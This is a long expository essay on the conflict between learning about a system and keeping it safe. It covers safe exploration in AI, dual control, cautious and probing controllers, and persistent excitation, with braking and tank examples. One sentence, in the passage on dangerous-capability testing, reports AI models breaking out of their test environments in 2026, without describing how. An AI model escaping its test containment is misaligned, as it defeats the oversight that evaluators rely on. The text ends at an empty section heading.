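# The conflict between learning about a system and keeping it safe while learning

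## Learning about a system by acting on it

Learning how a system responds usually requires acting on it, and the most informative actions are often the most likely to do damage. This conflict arises wherever people operate something they do not fully understand, such as a machine, a chemical plant or software. Control engineers have studied it since around 1960, when the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described controllers that must steer an uncertain system and investigate it at the same time. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers later studied it in programs that learn by trial and error.

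A driver testing the brakes of an unfamiliar car faces a conflict between learning and safety. Pressing the pedal lightly in a car park shows that the brakes work, but not how far the car will travel before it stops from 100 km/h on a wet road. A hard stop at that speed in the wet would show the distance, but the car might skid. Most drivers compromise by braking somewhat harder than they need to, at moderate speed on an empty stretch of road. It is not obvious that such a compromise always exists, or how much information or safety it gives up when it does.

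Two cases from AI have the same structure. In one, an agent (a program that chooses actions and learns from their results) explores its environment. In the other, a developer tests an AI model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks.

The agent's case became a standard AI safety problem when Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed "safe exploration" among five practical research problems about accidents. Their cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Common exploration methods chose actions at random or took an optimistic view of untried ones, and so did nothing to avoid danger. Engineers got round this by hand, for example by programming a robot helicopter to climb whenever it came too close to the ground. That works when the designers can list everything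 that might go wrong, which Amodei and colleagues thought unlikely for an agent running a power grid. They were hopeful all the same, because a little prior knowledge goes a long way: anyone who wants to learn about tigers can see that buying a book about them is safer than buying a tiger. (Somebody, of course, had to get close enough to a tiger to write the book.)

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a developer's dangerous-capability evaluation should measure what a model could do itself or enable a particular actor to do. The guide concedes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and says they should not, given incidents in 2026 in which models broke out of their test environments. A more realistic test is more informative but also closer to the harm the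 developer wants to learn about.

### The basic terms

The system is whatever the learner acts on: a car, an environment, an AI model. Its state is the set of facts about it that matter for what happens next, such as the car's position and speed. The input is what the learner does to it, which may be pressure on a pedal, a robot's action or a test task. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of the field, write the relation between them as

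xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ).

Here xₖ is the state at step k, uₖ is the input, and wₖ is noise, meaning disturbances that the learner does not control or predict, such as a gust of wind or a patch of gravel. Measurements are also noisy. The function f usually contains parameters, which are fixed numbers such as the strength of the car's brakes, and much of learning consists of estimating them. This description fits an AI model less well, because its abilities do not reduce to a few numbers, but the developer still infers something hidden from the model's responses to chosen inputs.

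A policy is a rule for choosing the next input from what the learner has seen so far. Each step has a cost (time, fuel, damage), and a good policy keeps the total low. Some authors count rewards instead, which only reverses the sign. Regret is the extra cost a learner incurs compared with someone who knew the system from the start. Its most important property is how fast it grows with the number of steps, T. The average regret per step shrinks towards zero if regret grows more slowly than T, but not if it grows in proportion to T.

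Uncertainty affects the choice of input through probing and caution. Probing means choosing an input partly for the information it will bring, while caution means choosing a smaller or safer input because the response is uncertain.

### Watching and intervening

A learner can passively record what happens in normal operation or actively choose inputs to find something out. Passive learning often reveals very little about what matters, although it seems safer.

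The grip between a tyre and the road rises as the tyre begins to slip, reaches a peak, and then falls. The peak determines how quickly the car can stop. In gentle driving the tyre stays far below it, where wet and dry roads produce only slightly different readings and sensor noise can hide the difference. Ojala (2026) notes in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* that sensors can generally observe the available friction only at the limits of grip. His method for mapping friction along a route therefore keeps only the high-slip moments and interpolates between them.

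In *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop*, Sullivan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) simulated an ordinary driver on a road whose surface kept changing, and used an estimator to infer friction from the driving. The estimator soon tracked the friction in use at each moment. But its estimate of the maximum friction, which an emergency stop depends on, stayed poor, and the uncertainty around that estimate never narrowed. More observation would not have helped much, because the car had not encountered the conditions that would reveal the maximum.

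Good control keeps a system's state close to where the operator wants it, so the data cover only a narrow range of states. In an emergency, the operator would need to know how the system behaves outside that range. Similarly, a developer who watches a model answer customers' questions about spreadsheets learns little about its ability to attack a network.

Intervening is the remedy, and the intervention can be unobtrusive. Sullivan and colleagues rule out periodic emergency stops because no driver would accept them. Their controller instead applies extra torque at the wheels to make the tyres slip more, while the car as a whole still follows the driver's pedals. In simulations with a mix of dry, wet and snowy roads, this identified the road surface whenever identification was possible. Better experiments can therefore resolve some of the conflict between learning and safety.

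### Three meanings of "safe"

Whether a better experiment exists depends on what "safe" means, and researchers have never settled on one definition. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, lists several: being able to return to a safe state with high probability, achieving a minimum reward, and satisfying a separate constraint. Most later results depend on one of three definitions.

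One approach to safety is to assign a numerical cost to damage and ask the learner to keep the expected total small, or below a limit. However, the expected total can be low even if a rare run is disastrous. If the limit is an expected cost of 1 per run, a policy with a cost of 0 in 999 runs and 1,000 in the remaining one meets it exactly. *SteinGate* (2026) and *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026), two papers on safe reinforcement learning, both start from this objection.

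Safety can be expressed as a constraint that forbids certain outcomes and limits the probability that the learner fails to avoid them. For example, a car must stop before the wall with probability at least 99.9%. Setting the probability to 100% gives a hard guarantee. A limit on each step is much weaker than the same limit on the whole run, since a 0.1% chance of failure per step, independent from step to step, gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) uses the stricter version, which limits the probability of any violation over the entire run. This limit must hold for every description of the system that was plausible at the outset, because the learner has to certify its policy before knowing which description is true.

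If safety means avoiding irreversible loss, it depends on what remains possible after an action. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) defined safety as the ability to return to earlier states, on the grounds that most physical systems would break before a learner had explored them reasonably well. A trap is a state from which good outcomes can no longer be reached, and it need not look like a failure. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) point out that some states are not failures themselves but lead to failure whatever the learner does next. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h twenty metres from a wall has not crashed, but it cannot stop in time, because even with good brakes it needs nearly fifty metres.

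### Three strengths of the claim

"Learning and safety conflict" can also mean several things, and evidence for a weak version often passes for evidence for a strong one.

In the mildest form of the conflict, a learner fails some of the time while it learns. Massiani and colleagues trained a learner on a simple simulated hovercraft for twenty runs. It entered the failure set four times, each of which only meant a restart, and ended with a policy that was safe almost everywhere that safety was possible. The experiment does not show that every method must fail four times, or at all.

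A stronger claim is that learning worsens performance by at least a computable amount, whatever the method. Establishing this requires a proof about all possible policies. *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (2020) gives one for a classic control problem, steering an unknown linear system when the penalty grows with the square of the error. Researchers had left open whether regret, the penalty beyond that of the best policy, could be held to order log T over T steps. The paper proved that the best attainable is order √T. Average regret per step can still fall over time. If total regret is about 100 units after 10,000 steps, it is about 1,000 after a million, so the average falls from a hundredth of a unit to a thousandth. The result covers only the penalty accumulated while the system runs.

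The strongest claim about this conflict is that safe learning is impossible. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers an agent guaranteed to eventually behave optimally in any computable environment. The paper proves that, under one assumption about the environment the agent actually meets, it will with probability 1 end up destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem does not cover agents that can rule out some environments in advance or that have a weaker guarantee.

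### One car, several answers

Saligrama works out a braking problem that illustrates these distinctions. A car starts at distance D from a wall. The driver chooses an entry speed v, and faster is better. The brakes can slow the car at a maximum rate θ, which the driver does not know, so full braking stops it after v²/(2θ) metres. The fastest safe speed is therefore √(2Dθ). Each stop gives a noisy measurement of θ, and the car then returns to its starting point.

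Suppose D is 50 metres, θ is 8 metres per second squared, and a single measurement is typically off by 0.8. The best speed is then about 102 km/h. Suppose also that the driver averages the measurements so far and acts as if that average were exactly right, which engineers call certainty equivalence. The typical error in the stopping point is 5 metres after one test stop, half a metre after 100, and 5 centimetres after 10,000. The policy therefore keeps improving if it is judged by a running penalty for each metre of overshoot. It never improves against a limit on the probability of overshooting, because the average is as likely to be too high as too low, and the car passes the 50-metre mark half the time however many tests came before. The shrinking overshoot doesn't help either if the mark is a cliff edge, where passing it by any distance means going over.

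The driver can fix this with a little caution. After 100 tests, subtracting about 0.19 from the estimate of θ brings the chance of overshooting on the next stop down to 1% and lowers the entry speed by only roughly 1 km/h. To limit the risk over a whole series of T stops, Saligrama's driver starts at the speed that would be safe with the weakest brakes thought possible, brakes fully every time, and speeds up as the range of plausible values narrows. The probability of even one overshoot is then at most 1/T², while regret grows only on the order of √(T log T). The conflict nearly disappears here because braking fully both keeps the car safe and measures the brakes.

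That result depends on two conditions. The first is that testing must not use up the brakes. In another of Saligrama's examples, a device has a fixed margin for heat that every command may deplete and that never recovers. However long the run, only a bounded amount of evidence can be gathered before the margin would run out on a worn device, so a learner who must stay safe whether or not the device is worn can have regret that grows in proportion to T. The second condition is that the driver must know a minimum strength for the brakes that is above zero. If the brakes might not work at all, the weakest plausible value of θ is zero, and so is the safe entry speed. No test at any speed can then be guaranteed safe, and the driver has to get the missing knowledge from somewhere else or accept the risk.

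### How this differs from exploration and exploitation

This conflict differs from the trade-off between exploration and exploitation in machine learning, where the usual example involves mistakes that do little harm. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide the evening between trying new machines and playing the best one so far. A bad trial wastes a coin and a little time, and the gambler can always return to the better machine.

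Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, observe that nearly all the theory of sequential decisions assumes recoverability of this kind. Some papers limit how bad a reward can be. Others let the environment reset after each attempt, or assume that the agent can reach any state from any other. Cohen and colleagues remark that there is no real danger in an environment of this last kind. A learner can then be optimistic and try whatever is untested in case it turns out to be best, because the gains eventually outweigh the mistakes.

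Optimistic exploration is reckless when an agent can't recover from its mistakes. Liaw and Plaut cite a simple example called the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions, one with an unbounded reward and the other with an unbounded loss, and it can't tell which is which, so it can only guess. A better exploration schedule doesn't help, because the first informative trial may be the catastrophe. The agent needs something from outside the experiment: prior knowledge, a safe action to fall back on, or advice.

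### The risk of not learning

In each round of Liaw and Plaut's model, the agent may abstain and receive a reward of zero. Abstaining gives it no information about what would have happened if it had acted. An agent that always abstains avoids catastrophe but forgoes every benefit of acting.

In many systems, failing to act is also unsafe. An emergency braking system has to act on some estimate of the road's grip, even if that estimate is poor. Sullivan and colleagues explain that if the estimate is too high, the car brakes too late to avoid a collision. If it is too low, drivers lose confidence in the system and may switch it off. They cite American tests from 2022 in which such systems prevented only 30% of collisions at an approach speed of 40 mph.

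Skipping a dangerous test does not change whether a model has the ability being tested. If the model has it, users will discover it after release. Some of them will be malicious, and none will be working inside a test environment. Testing before release does not remove this risk entirely because, as CSIS notes, it cannot predict every danger. CSIS therefore wants government agencies that buy frontier models to require repeated evaluations, with a new assessment whenever a model's performance changes materially.

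## Dual control: one action that both steers and teaches

In 1960 and 1961 Feldbaum proposed a way to work out how much probing is worthwhile. Control engineers call an input's influence on what the learner knows afterwards the dual effect. In dual control the learner picks the input with the lowest expected total loss, counting both the immediate loss and the later loss that the input's information will prevent. In *Dual Control Revisited*, Rantzer summarizes Feldbaum's idea by saying that control should be "probing as well as directing".

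If the method worked everywhere, we could resolve the conflict between learning and safety by calculating whether the information from each risky test was worth the risk.

### Adding the unknowns to the state

Feldbaum treated the unknown parameters as part of the system's state. Klenske and Hennig (2015) explain in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that probability distributions can describe uncertainty about how a machine works in the same way as uncertainty about where it is. The learner cannot observe the parameters directly, so it keeps a probability distribution over their possible values, called a belief, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each measurement.

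A small example shows how this works. Let y be the deviation of a tank's temperature from its target, and let u be the setting of a valve whose effect nobody has measured. The next deviation is

y′ = y + b·u + noise.

The noise has mean 0 and variance 1, and the penalty at each step is (y′)². The gain b is the valve's unknown strength. The learner's belief about b is a bell curve with mean m and variance p, so the learner needs only y, m and p to make its next decision.

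Dynamic programming solves such problems backwards from the last step. Let Vₖ(y, m, p) be the lowest expected total cost from step k to the end. It obeys the Bellman equation:

Vₖ(y, m, p) = min over u of { (y + mu)² + pu² + 1 + E[Vₖ₊₁(y′, m′, p′)] }.

The term (y + mu)² is the squared deviation the learner would expect if b were exactly m. The term pu² is the extra squared deviation expected from uncertainty about b, and because it grows with the square of the input, it favours small inputs. The 1 is the noise variance, which no input can reduce. The last term is the expected cost of all later steps, given the belief (m′, p′) the learner will then hold. Learning has value only through this last term, because a larger input now leaves a smaller variance p′ for later.

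That last term separates dual control from ordinary adaptive control, which learns only from measurements already made. Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, calls this ordinary learning "accidental". The controller improves its estimates when its inputs happen to be informative, but it never chooses an input for that reason. This is enough when a linear system has known parameters, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. The inputs then do not affect how uncertain the controller will be, so the best controller does not probe.

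### Two ways to ignore the future

Suppose now that y = 1, m = 0.2 and p = 1. Under the learner's belief, the valve probably works in the positive direction, but there is a 42% chance that b is negative.

A certainty-equivalent controller acts as if b were exactly 0.2. It chooses u to make y + mu zero, which gives u = −y/m = −5. If b is 0.2, the expected cost is 1, the lowest possible. But under the belief, b could also be 1, which would send the temperature to about −4, or −1, which would send it to about 6. The expected cost averaged over the whole belief is 26.

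A cautious controller includes the term pu² and still ignores later steps. Setting the derivative of (y + mu)² + pu² to zero gives

u = −m·y/(m² + p),

which is about −0.19. The expected cost is now 1.96. Doing nothing would cost 2.00, so the cautious input barely differs from leaving the valve alone.

The two inputs also differ in what they teach. After each step the learner sees y′ − y, which is bu plus noise. Dividing by u gives a reading of b whose error has variance 1/u², and the inverse variances of independent readings add up, so

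1/p′ = 1/p + u².

The table compares five inputs. Its last column assumes a two-step run in which the learner uses the cautious input at the second step. That choice is optimal because there is no later step in which to use anything learned from the second.

| Input u | Expected cost of next step | Variance of b afterwards | Expected cost of two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (do nothing) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4.92 |
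| −0.19 (cautious) | 1.96 | 0.96 | 4.86 |
| −0.5 (mild probe) | 2.06 | 0.80 | 4.70 |
| −1 (strong probe) | 2.64 | 0.50 | 4.95 |
| −5 (certainty-equivalent) | 26.00 | 0.04 | 28.0 |

The certainty-equivalent input is by far the most informative, although its formula has no term for information. The information is a side effect of an input that controls the system very badly.

### The turn-off effect

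The cautious controller can get stuck because high uncertainty makes its inputs small, and small inputs give it almost no information to reduce that uncertainty. Engineers call this the turn-off effect. In the example, one cautious step reduces the variance of b only from 1 to 0.96, so the next decision is almost the same as the last.

When m = 0, the cautious input is exactly zero at every temperature, so the belief never changes and the controller never moves the valve, even if the tank boils. When m = 0.2, the controller eventually learns properly, but only once the temperature is far from its target. The cautious input is proportional to y, so it grows as noise pushes the temperature away from the target. At y = 10 it is −1.92, enough to cut the variance from 1 to about 0.21.

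In his lecture course *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, Ritschel (2025) adds that the effect is worse when parameters change over time. While the controller is switched off, its parameter estimates go out of date and become even more uncertain. He considers cautious control suitable for systems with constant or nearly constant parameters, but generally unsuitable for time-varying systems.

### When a probe pays for itself

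Setting u = −1 raises the cost of the next step by 0.68 compared with the cautious input, but it also halves the variance of b, which lowers the cost of the step after by about 0.58. Over two steps, the strong probe is therefore slightly worse than the cautious input, while the mild probe at −0.5 has the lowest total cost of any input in the table. Over three steps, even the strong probe is better than staying cautious throughout, because a controller that remains uncertain about b continues to incur extra cost while the temperature drifts.

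The strong probe lets the learner respond differently to different valves. If b is really −1, the valve works backwards. The probe then sends the temperature to about 2, which is worse than where it began, but the mean of the belief moves from 0.2 to about −0.4. The next cautious input is about +1.2, the first in the right direction. If b were +1, the same probe would bring the temperature to about zero and move the mean to 0.6.

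Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, prove that this exchange is exact. For any input, the expected value of m² + p after the measurement equals its value before. In the example, it is 1.04 throughout. On average, a probe moves part of the sum from p, which the controller can only be cautious about, to m², which the controller can act on.

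Probing is therefore more useful when many steps remain, when the estimate is too close to zero to act on, and when errors late in the run matter a lot. It is of little use if normal operation is already informative or the run is about to end.

### Why the equation is rarely solvable

The Bellman equation gives a complete answer in principle. In practice, Tse wrote, the problem "only begins with these equations".

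One algebraic obstacle is that inference makes the augmented system nonlinear even when the physical system is linear, because the belief after a measurement depends on the input in a complicated way. Klenske and Hennig work through a system much like the tank. With one step left, the best input is the simple cautious formula. With two steps left, the learner must average over everything it might observe after the first input. The second input is then a ratio of polynomials in the unknown gain, and the cost includes the square of that input, so the average has no closed formula. They could still find the best first input by random sampling. It could lie on either side of zero, since a push in either direction reveals the gain. They knew of no case where sampling had solved the problem for longer runs with continuous states.

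The other obstacle is the size of the table needed for V. The tank's table has only three dimensions, so a computer can fill it in. Tse's test problem had three state variables and six unknown parameters. A Gaussian belief about these nine quantities has nine means and 45 variances and covariances, so a table with only ten values for each would have 10⁵⁴ entries.

Engineers were already flying adaptive autopilots without waiting for a solution. Rantzer describes the period as having several schemes but no analysis, and he lists the November 1967 crash of an X-15 rocket plane among its flight-test disasters.

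### Separating caution from probing

In the 1970s Edison Tse and Yaakov Bar-Shalom developed the best-known approximation. Their method first plans a path as if the estimates were right, then approximates the cost of small departures from that path, including the measurements still to come. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, show that the expected cost of an input then splits into three parts:

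J = J_D + J_C + J_P.

J_D is the deterministic cost, which would remain if there were no uncertainty. J_C, the caution term, covers uncertainty that the present input cannot reduce, such as the current error in the estimates and future noise. The input still affects how much that uncertainty adds to the cost. For example, a larger valve setting magnifies an error in b. J_P, the probing term, covers the uncertainty that will remain when the learner makes later decisions. A more informative input lowers J_P. The weight on the remaining uncertainty is approximately the value of information, in the same units as every other cost.

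Bar-Shalom and Tse's first numerical case had an unknown gain and a run of two steps. The deterministic cost was lowest at an input of 2.53. The caution term rose steeply with the input and the probing term fell gently, so the sum of the three was lowest at 1.33. Accounting for uncertainty therefore reduced the best input overall, even though information had a positive value. They checked this with 10,000 simulations for each candidate input and found that the true optimum was 1.63, so the approximation had been somewhat too cautious.

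### What the simulations found

This work had mixed results. Much of it appeared in an economics journal, because a government that sets policy with an estimated model of the economy is also steering a system it does not fully understand.

Tse's 1974 simulations were the most encouraging. His controllers had 20 steps to bring a system with six unknown parameters to a target, and he ran each controller 20 times. The average cost was 114 for certainty equivalence and 14 for dual control, compared with 6 for a controller that knew the parameters. The highest cost in a single run was 458 for certainty equivalence and 53 for dual control. The dual controller's input cost before the final stage was more than twice that of certainty equivalence, but its better estimates reduced the rest of the cost by more than this increase.

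Certainty equivalence did slightly better on a harder version of the task, in which the controllers had to hit an exact point instead of a surface. Its average cost was 104, compared with 28 for dual control. It improved because the harder target required larger inputs, which gave it more information about the system.

Bar-Shalom and Tse got much less favorable results two years later, when they compared their method with simpler controllers on seven versions of the two-step problem. A cautious controller that ignored future learning did better in six of them. The exception was the version in which the gain had an estimated mean of zero. There, all the other controllers applied an input of zero and incurred an average cost of 24.1, while the dual controller probed and reduced the cost to 18.7, against an optimum of 17.6. Even a crude probe was a large improvement in that case because the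 turn-off effect was total. In the other six, the first input provided some information about the system even without deliberate probing.

Norman (1976), in *First Order Dual Control*, varied the stakes. His controllers had to keep a system at zero for nine steps and then reach a target on the tenth. A distant final target makes good estimates much more valuable. These were the average costs over 100 runs:

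| Final target | Parameters known | Certainty equivalence | Cautious | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.25 | 17.36 | 9.67 | 10.49 |
| 10 | 5.65 | 31.98 | 46.53 | 18.72 |
| 100 | 54 | 1,726 | 3,512 | 163 |
| 1,000 | 4,947 | 161,511 | 83,697 | 5,963 |

Probing cut the cost by more than 90% when a great deal was at stake at the end, but was slightly wasteful when nothing was.

Norman also found that active learning did clearly worse when he made the system respond more strongly to inputs and let each disturbance persist. Over three sets of runs, the cautious controller averaged 15.9 and the dual controller 20.5 (lower is better), a difference too large to be due to chance. In one run, for example, the true gain was 1, but the early data had produced an estimate of 0.157. Because a small input would reveal little if the gain were that low, the dual controller chose a large one, −8.1. It expected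 this to move the system by about 1.3, but the system moved by 8.1, and the controller had to spend the next step correcting the error. It scored 47.7 on that run, against 12.4 for the cautious controller, whose first input was about −1.

The error came from Norman's approximation, which did not allow enough for the chance that the gain was much larger than the estimate. An exact solution of the Bellman equation would have allowed for it. The error is still a problem for anyone hoping to use dual control for safety, because the same ignorance that the probe was meant to reduce led the learner to overestimate the probe's value and underestimate its danger.

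### Approximations in use

*Adaptive dual control* (2002), an encyclopedia chapter, describes how many practical methods start from the cautious input and add something to keep it from switching off. Ritschel's lectures list the usual ways to do this: set a minimum size for the input or a maximum for the variance, add a deliberate disturbance to the normal input, or include a bonus for information in the objective function.

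The bonus is popular because it needs no planning ahead, but its weight is delicate. In the tank example, suppose the learner subtracts λpu² from the expected cost, where pu² measures the information gained and λ is the weight. The best input becomes

u = −m·y/(m² + (1 − λ)p).

With λ = 0, the formula gives the cautious controller. A weight of 0.64 gives the mild probe, −0.5, and a weight of 1 gives the certainty-equivalent input, −5. At 1.04 the bonus cancels the cost of large inputs, so the best input is infinite. The method has no rule for choosing 0.64 over other weights, but for some problems researchers can choose the bonus in a principled way. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) shows that for linear systems with quadratic costs, well-designed bonuses lead to simple controllers that take little computation. Regret bounds address the minimum amount of probing such systems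 need.

Other recent work goes back to the Bellman equation and solves small cases properly. Wang, Colin and colleagues, in *Revisiting Dynamic Programming for Exploration*, study a two-step problem in which the best input for a known parameter θ would be −θ. Apart from constants, the first decision comes down to minimising

u² + 2mu + p/(1 + pu²).

The first two terms pull the input towards −m, the certainty-equivalent choice. The last term, the variance that will remain, pulls it away from zero. If m = 0, the formula gives no probing as long as p is at most 1, the variance of the noise. Above that threshold, it gives an input of size √((p − 1)/p), in either direction. For longer runs, the method solves the two-step problem again at every step. Over ten steps it compared well with five standard exploration rules, though its designers warn that no approximation is sure to perform best every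 time.

Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson study runs that never end, in which later costs count for progressively less. To make the mathematics manageable, they replace the Gaussian surprise in each measurement with a simpler random variable that has the same mean and variance. In their numerical example, this variable is a coin flip. They prove that the Bellman equation then has a unique solution within a suitable class of functions and that standard algorithms converge to it. In the example, the best policy differs from the certainty-equivalent input only where the estimate is small and the variance large, which is where a cautious controller would switch off. It is still an open question how closely the simplified problem matches the original.

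### Losses that are hard to price

Dual control decides how much to probe by measuring risk and the value of information on the same scale. The decision is only as good as the cost function, which specifies how bad each outcome is, and the prior, which is the initial belief about how likely each outcome is. Both are hardest to get right for catastrophic losses.

Suppose the tank bursts if the temperature strays more than 5 from its target in either direction. With the beliefs above, the strong probe has about a 0.15% chance of bursting it on the next step, and the cautious input about 0.004%. The squared cost barely reflects this danger, because it is only slightly higher for a deviation of 5.1 than for one of 4.9. The designer therefore has to add a penalty for bursting. A penalty of 100 adds about 0.15 to the expected cost of the strong probe, and a penalty of 10,000 adds about 15. Whether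 to probe depends on the size of the penalty, and there may be no evidence to base it on. An infinite penalty doesn't help, because Gaussian noise gives every input some chance of bursting the tank, including no input at all. Every option would then have infinite expected cost, and the method could not rank them.

The odds are no more reliable, because they come from a prior that puts the chance that b exceeds 5 in magnitude at less than one in a million. If b is 10, the strong probe sends the temperature to −9 and bursts the tank at once. Norman's runaway controller made the same kind of mistake, but it could correct the error on the next step. Even an exactly solved dual controller depends on its prior in this way, and it may also stop exploring while its estimate is still wrong.

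Defenders of dual control have a good answer to part of this objection. The theory can account for irreversible harm, because the Bellman equation can represent a burst tank as a state with a high penalty at every later step and nothing left to learn. It also accounts for the danger of doing nothing, which a simple rule against risky inputs would miss. If the controller leaves the valve alone, noise will usually push the temperature past the limit within a few dozen steps. Some probing is then safer, and dual control can calculate how much, once the designer sets a penalty for the harm.

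A more radical approach is to take safety out of the cost function and make it a hard constraint. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does this and gives exploration a separate budget. At each planning step, the method generates informative manoeuvres and pairs each one with a backup plan. It keeps only the pairs that would be safe for every parameter value still possible and every disturbance within a known bound. It then drops those that would exceed the budget and picks the remaining manoeuvre expected to reduce uncertainty most. If no pair remains, the vehicle follows a backup plan.

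They prove that a system controlled in this way never violates its safety constraints and that the predicted cost of exploring stays within the budget. They assume that the true parameters lie inside a set known from the start, that the bound on disturbances is correct, that the learner observes the full state, and that a safe backup exists at every planning step. The budget limits only the predicted cost, since the actual cost depends on the unknown parameters.

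In the main case study, a quadrotor drone with an unknown drag coefficient had to fly past obstacles. On the first of three courses, it took 18.7 seconds without learning, 10.8 when it learned passively and 10.0 with the new method. A controller with a weighted information bonus finished with the most precise drag estimate but took 14.0 seconds. The new method used none of its exploration budget on that course and very little on the other two. Passive learning had already removed more than 98% of the uncertainty on each course, so learning and performance conflicted only mildly in these flights.

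The hard constraint depends only on which values of b the prior allows, not on how likely each one is. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) treats the cost similarly.

 

*On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* minimises the worst-case cost over a set of models instead of averaging over a prior. The models differ, among other things, in whether an input pushes the system forwards or backwards. The paper derives an explicit formula for the optimal cost. The best controller adds a random component to its input when it still needs to learn the parameters.

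In the tank example, the inputs the learner may use depend heavily on the assumed limits. Suppose b lies between −2 and 2 and the noise never exceeds 3 in size. Starting from y = 1, the temperature is certain to stay within 5 of its target on the next step if 1 + 2|u| + 3 is at most 5, so the learner may use any input up to 0.5 in size. This permits the mild probe and rules out the strong one, without needing a penalty for a burst tank. If b could be anywhere between −10 and 10, the largest permitted input would be 0.1, from which the learner would learn almost nothing. If the noise could reach 4, only an input of zero would be permitted.

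## Persistent excitation: how much a system must be disturbed to be known

In the last version of the tank, the safe inputs were too small for the learner to learn much from them. Small inputs make learning slow in some systems and impossible in others. Control engineers call a series of inputs persistently exciting when it varies enough to reveal every unknown parameter.

### What the condition requires

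Suppose the measurements follow

yₖ = φₖᵀθ + noise,

where θ is the list of unknown parameters and φₖ, the regressor, is the list of known quantities that multiply them, such as recent inputs and states. The regressor is persistently exciting if there is a number α > 0 and a window length T such that, for every starting time k,

(1/T) Σ φₜφₜᵀ ⪰ αI,

where the sum runs over the T steps from k and I is the identity matrix. The symbol ⪰ is a statement about directions in the space of parameters. For any direction v of length 1, the average of (φₜᵀv)² over the window must be at least α. If the average were zero in some direction, the parameters could shift any distance that way without changing a single prediction, so no amount of such data would reveal the shift. The condition must hold for every starting time, so a lively first day does not make up for a quiet year. Farokhi, Leong and colleagues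 (2021), in *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, add an upper bound to the definition, which stops the signals from growing without limit.

Consider a valve that acts over two steps:

yₖ = b₁uₖ + b₂uₖ₋₁ + noise.

If the learner holds the valve at a constant setting c, every measurement is (b₁ + b₂)c plus noise. The learner can estimate the sum b₁ + b₂, which engineers call the static gain, but cannot distinguish b₁ = 3, b₂ = −1 from b₁ = b₂ = 1, even with a larger c.

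A learner can determine both parameters by applying a sine wave, uₖ = sin(ωk). A linear system responds with a sine wave of the same frequency, and the learner can calculate b₁ and b₂ from the size and delay of that response. A single sine wave is not enough if the model has a third parameter, b₃, multiplying uₖ₋₂. For a sine wave, uₖ + uₖ₋₂ always equals 2cos(ω)uₖ₋₁, so uₖ₋₂ is a combination of the other two terms and the learner can't separate its effect from theirs. *Accurate Parameter Estimation for Risk-aware Autonomous Systems* (2020) states the general rule as a theorem. A regressor with N entries needs an input with at least N spectral lines, where a constant counts as one line and a sine wave as two.

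An input can meet the condition and still provide information very slowly. For the two-parameter valve, the averaged matrix has strength (1 + cos ω)/2 in its best direction and (1 − cos ω)/2 in its worst. With ω = 0.1, or about 63 steps per cycle, these are 0.9975 and 0.0025. Successive inputs are then nearly equal, so the sine wave is almost as uninformative as a constant. The learner needs about 400 times as many samples to learn b₁ − b₂ as to learn b₁ + b₂ equally well. This is a problem because operators are usually most willing to allow slow, smooth inputs.

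### One record that contains every other

An input sequence is persistently exciting of order k if no single linear relation holds for every run of k consecutive inputs. A constant input has order 1, because each input equals the one before. A sine wave has order 2.

Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues (2005), in *A note on persistency of excitation*, studied linear systems that do not change over time and that the inputs can steer to any state. They proved that if the input in a single recorded run has order n + L, where n is the number of state variables, then every possible behaviour of the system over L steps is a weighted sum of L-step stretches of that record. The learner can therefore predict and control the system directly from the record, without estimating any parameters.

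The record can be short. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the minimum length as (m + 1)(n + L) − 1 samples, where m is the number of inputs, n the number of state variables and L the number of steps in each stretch. With one input, two state variables and stretches of ten steps, that is 23 samples.

The lemma places no condition on the size of the inputs. If the learner divides every input by a thousand, the order stays the same and the 23 samples still suffice. In a linear system, then, learning and safety conflict only because of noise. With perfect measurements, the learner could make its experiment as gentle as it likes.

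### The price of small inputs

Suppose the learner wants to know a single gain b, the measurements are bu plus noise of variance 1, and the inputs alternate between +A and −A. After N samples the standard error of the estimate is

1/(A√N).

Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 10,000 samples at amplitude 1 and 1,000,000 at amplitude 0.1. At one sample per second, that is under three hours compared with nearly twelve days. Keeping the disturbance small for safety therefore slows learning in a linear system but does not prevent it.

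Whether the slower experiment is better depends on what "safe" means. If the penalty is the squared deviation, each sample adds b²A² and the total is 10,000b² at either amplitude, so the slower experiment has no advantage. If the tank bursts at some limit, the smaller amplitude can keep the experiment well inside that limit when the larger one would cross it.

A long experiment adds risk, because even a tiny chance per step that noise bursts the tank adds up over a million steps. This matters mainly if the tank is running only for the test and would otherwise be idle. The calculation also assumes that b stays constant for twelve days. If the valve wears noticeably in that time, the early samples no longer describe how it behaves.

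### Quiet systems and sudden bursts

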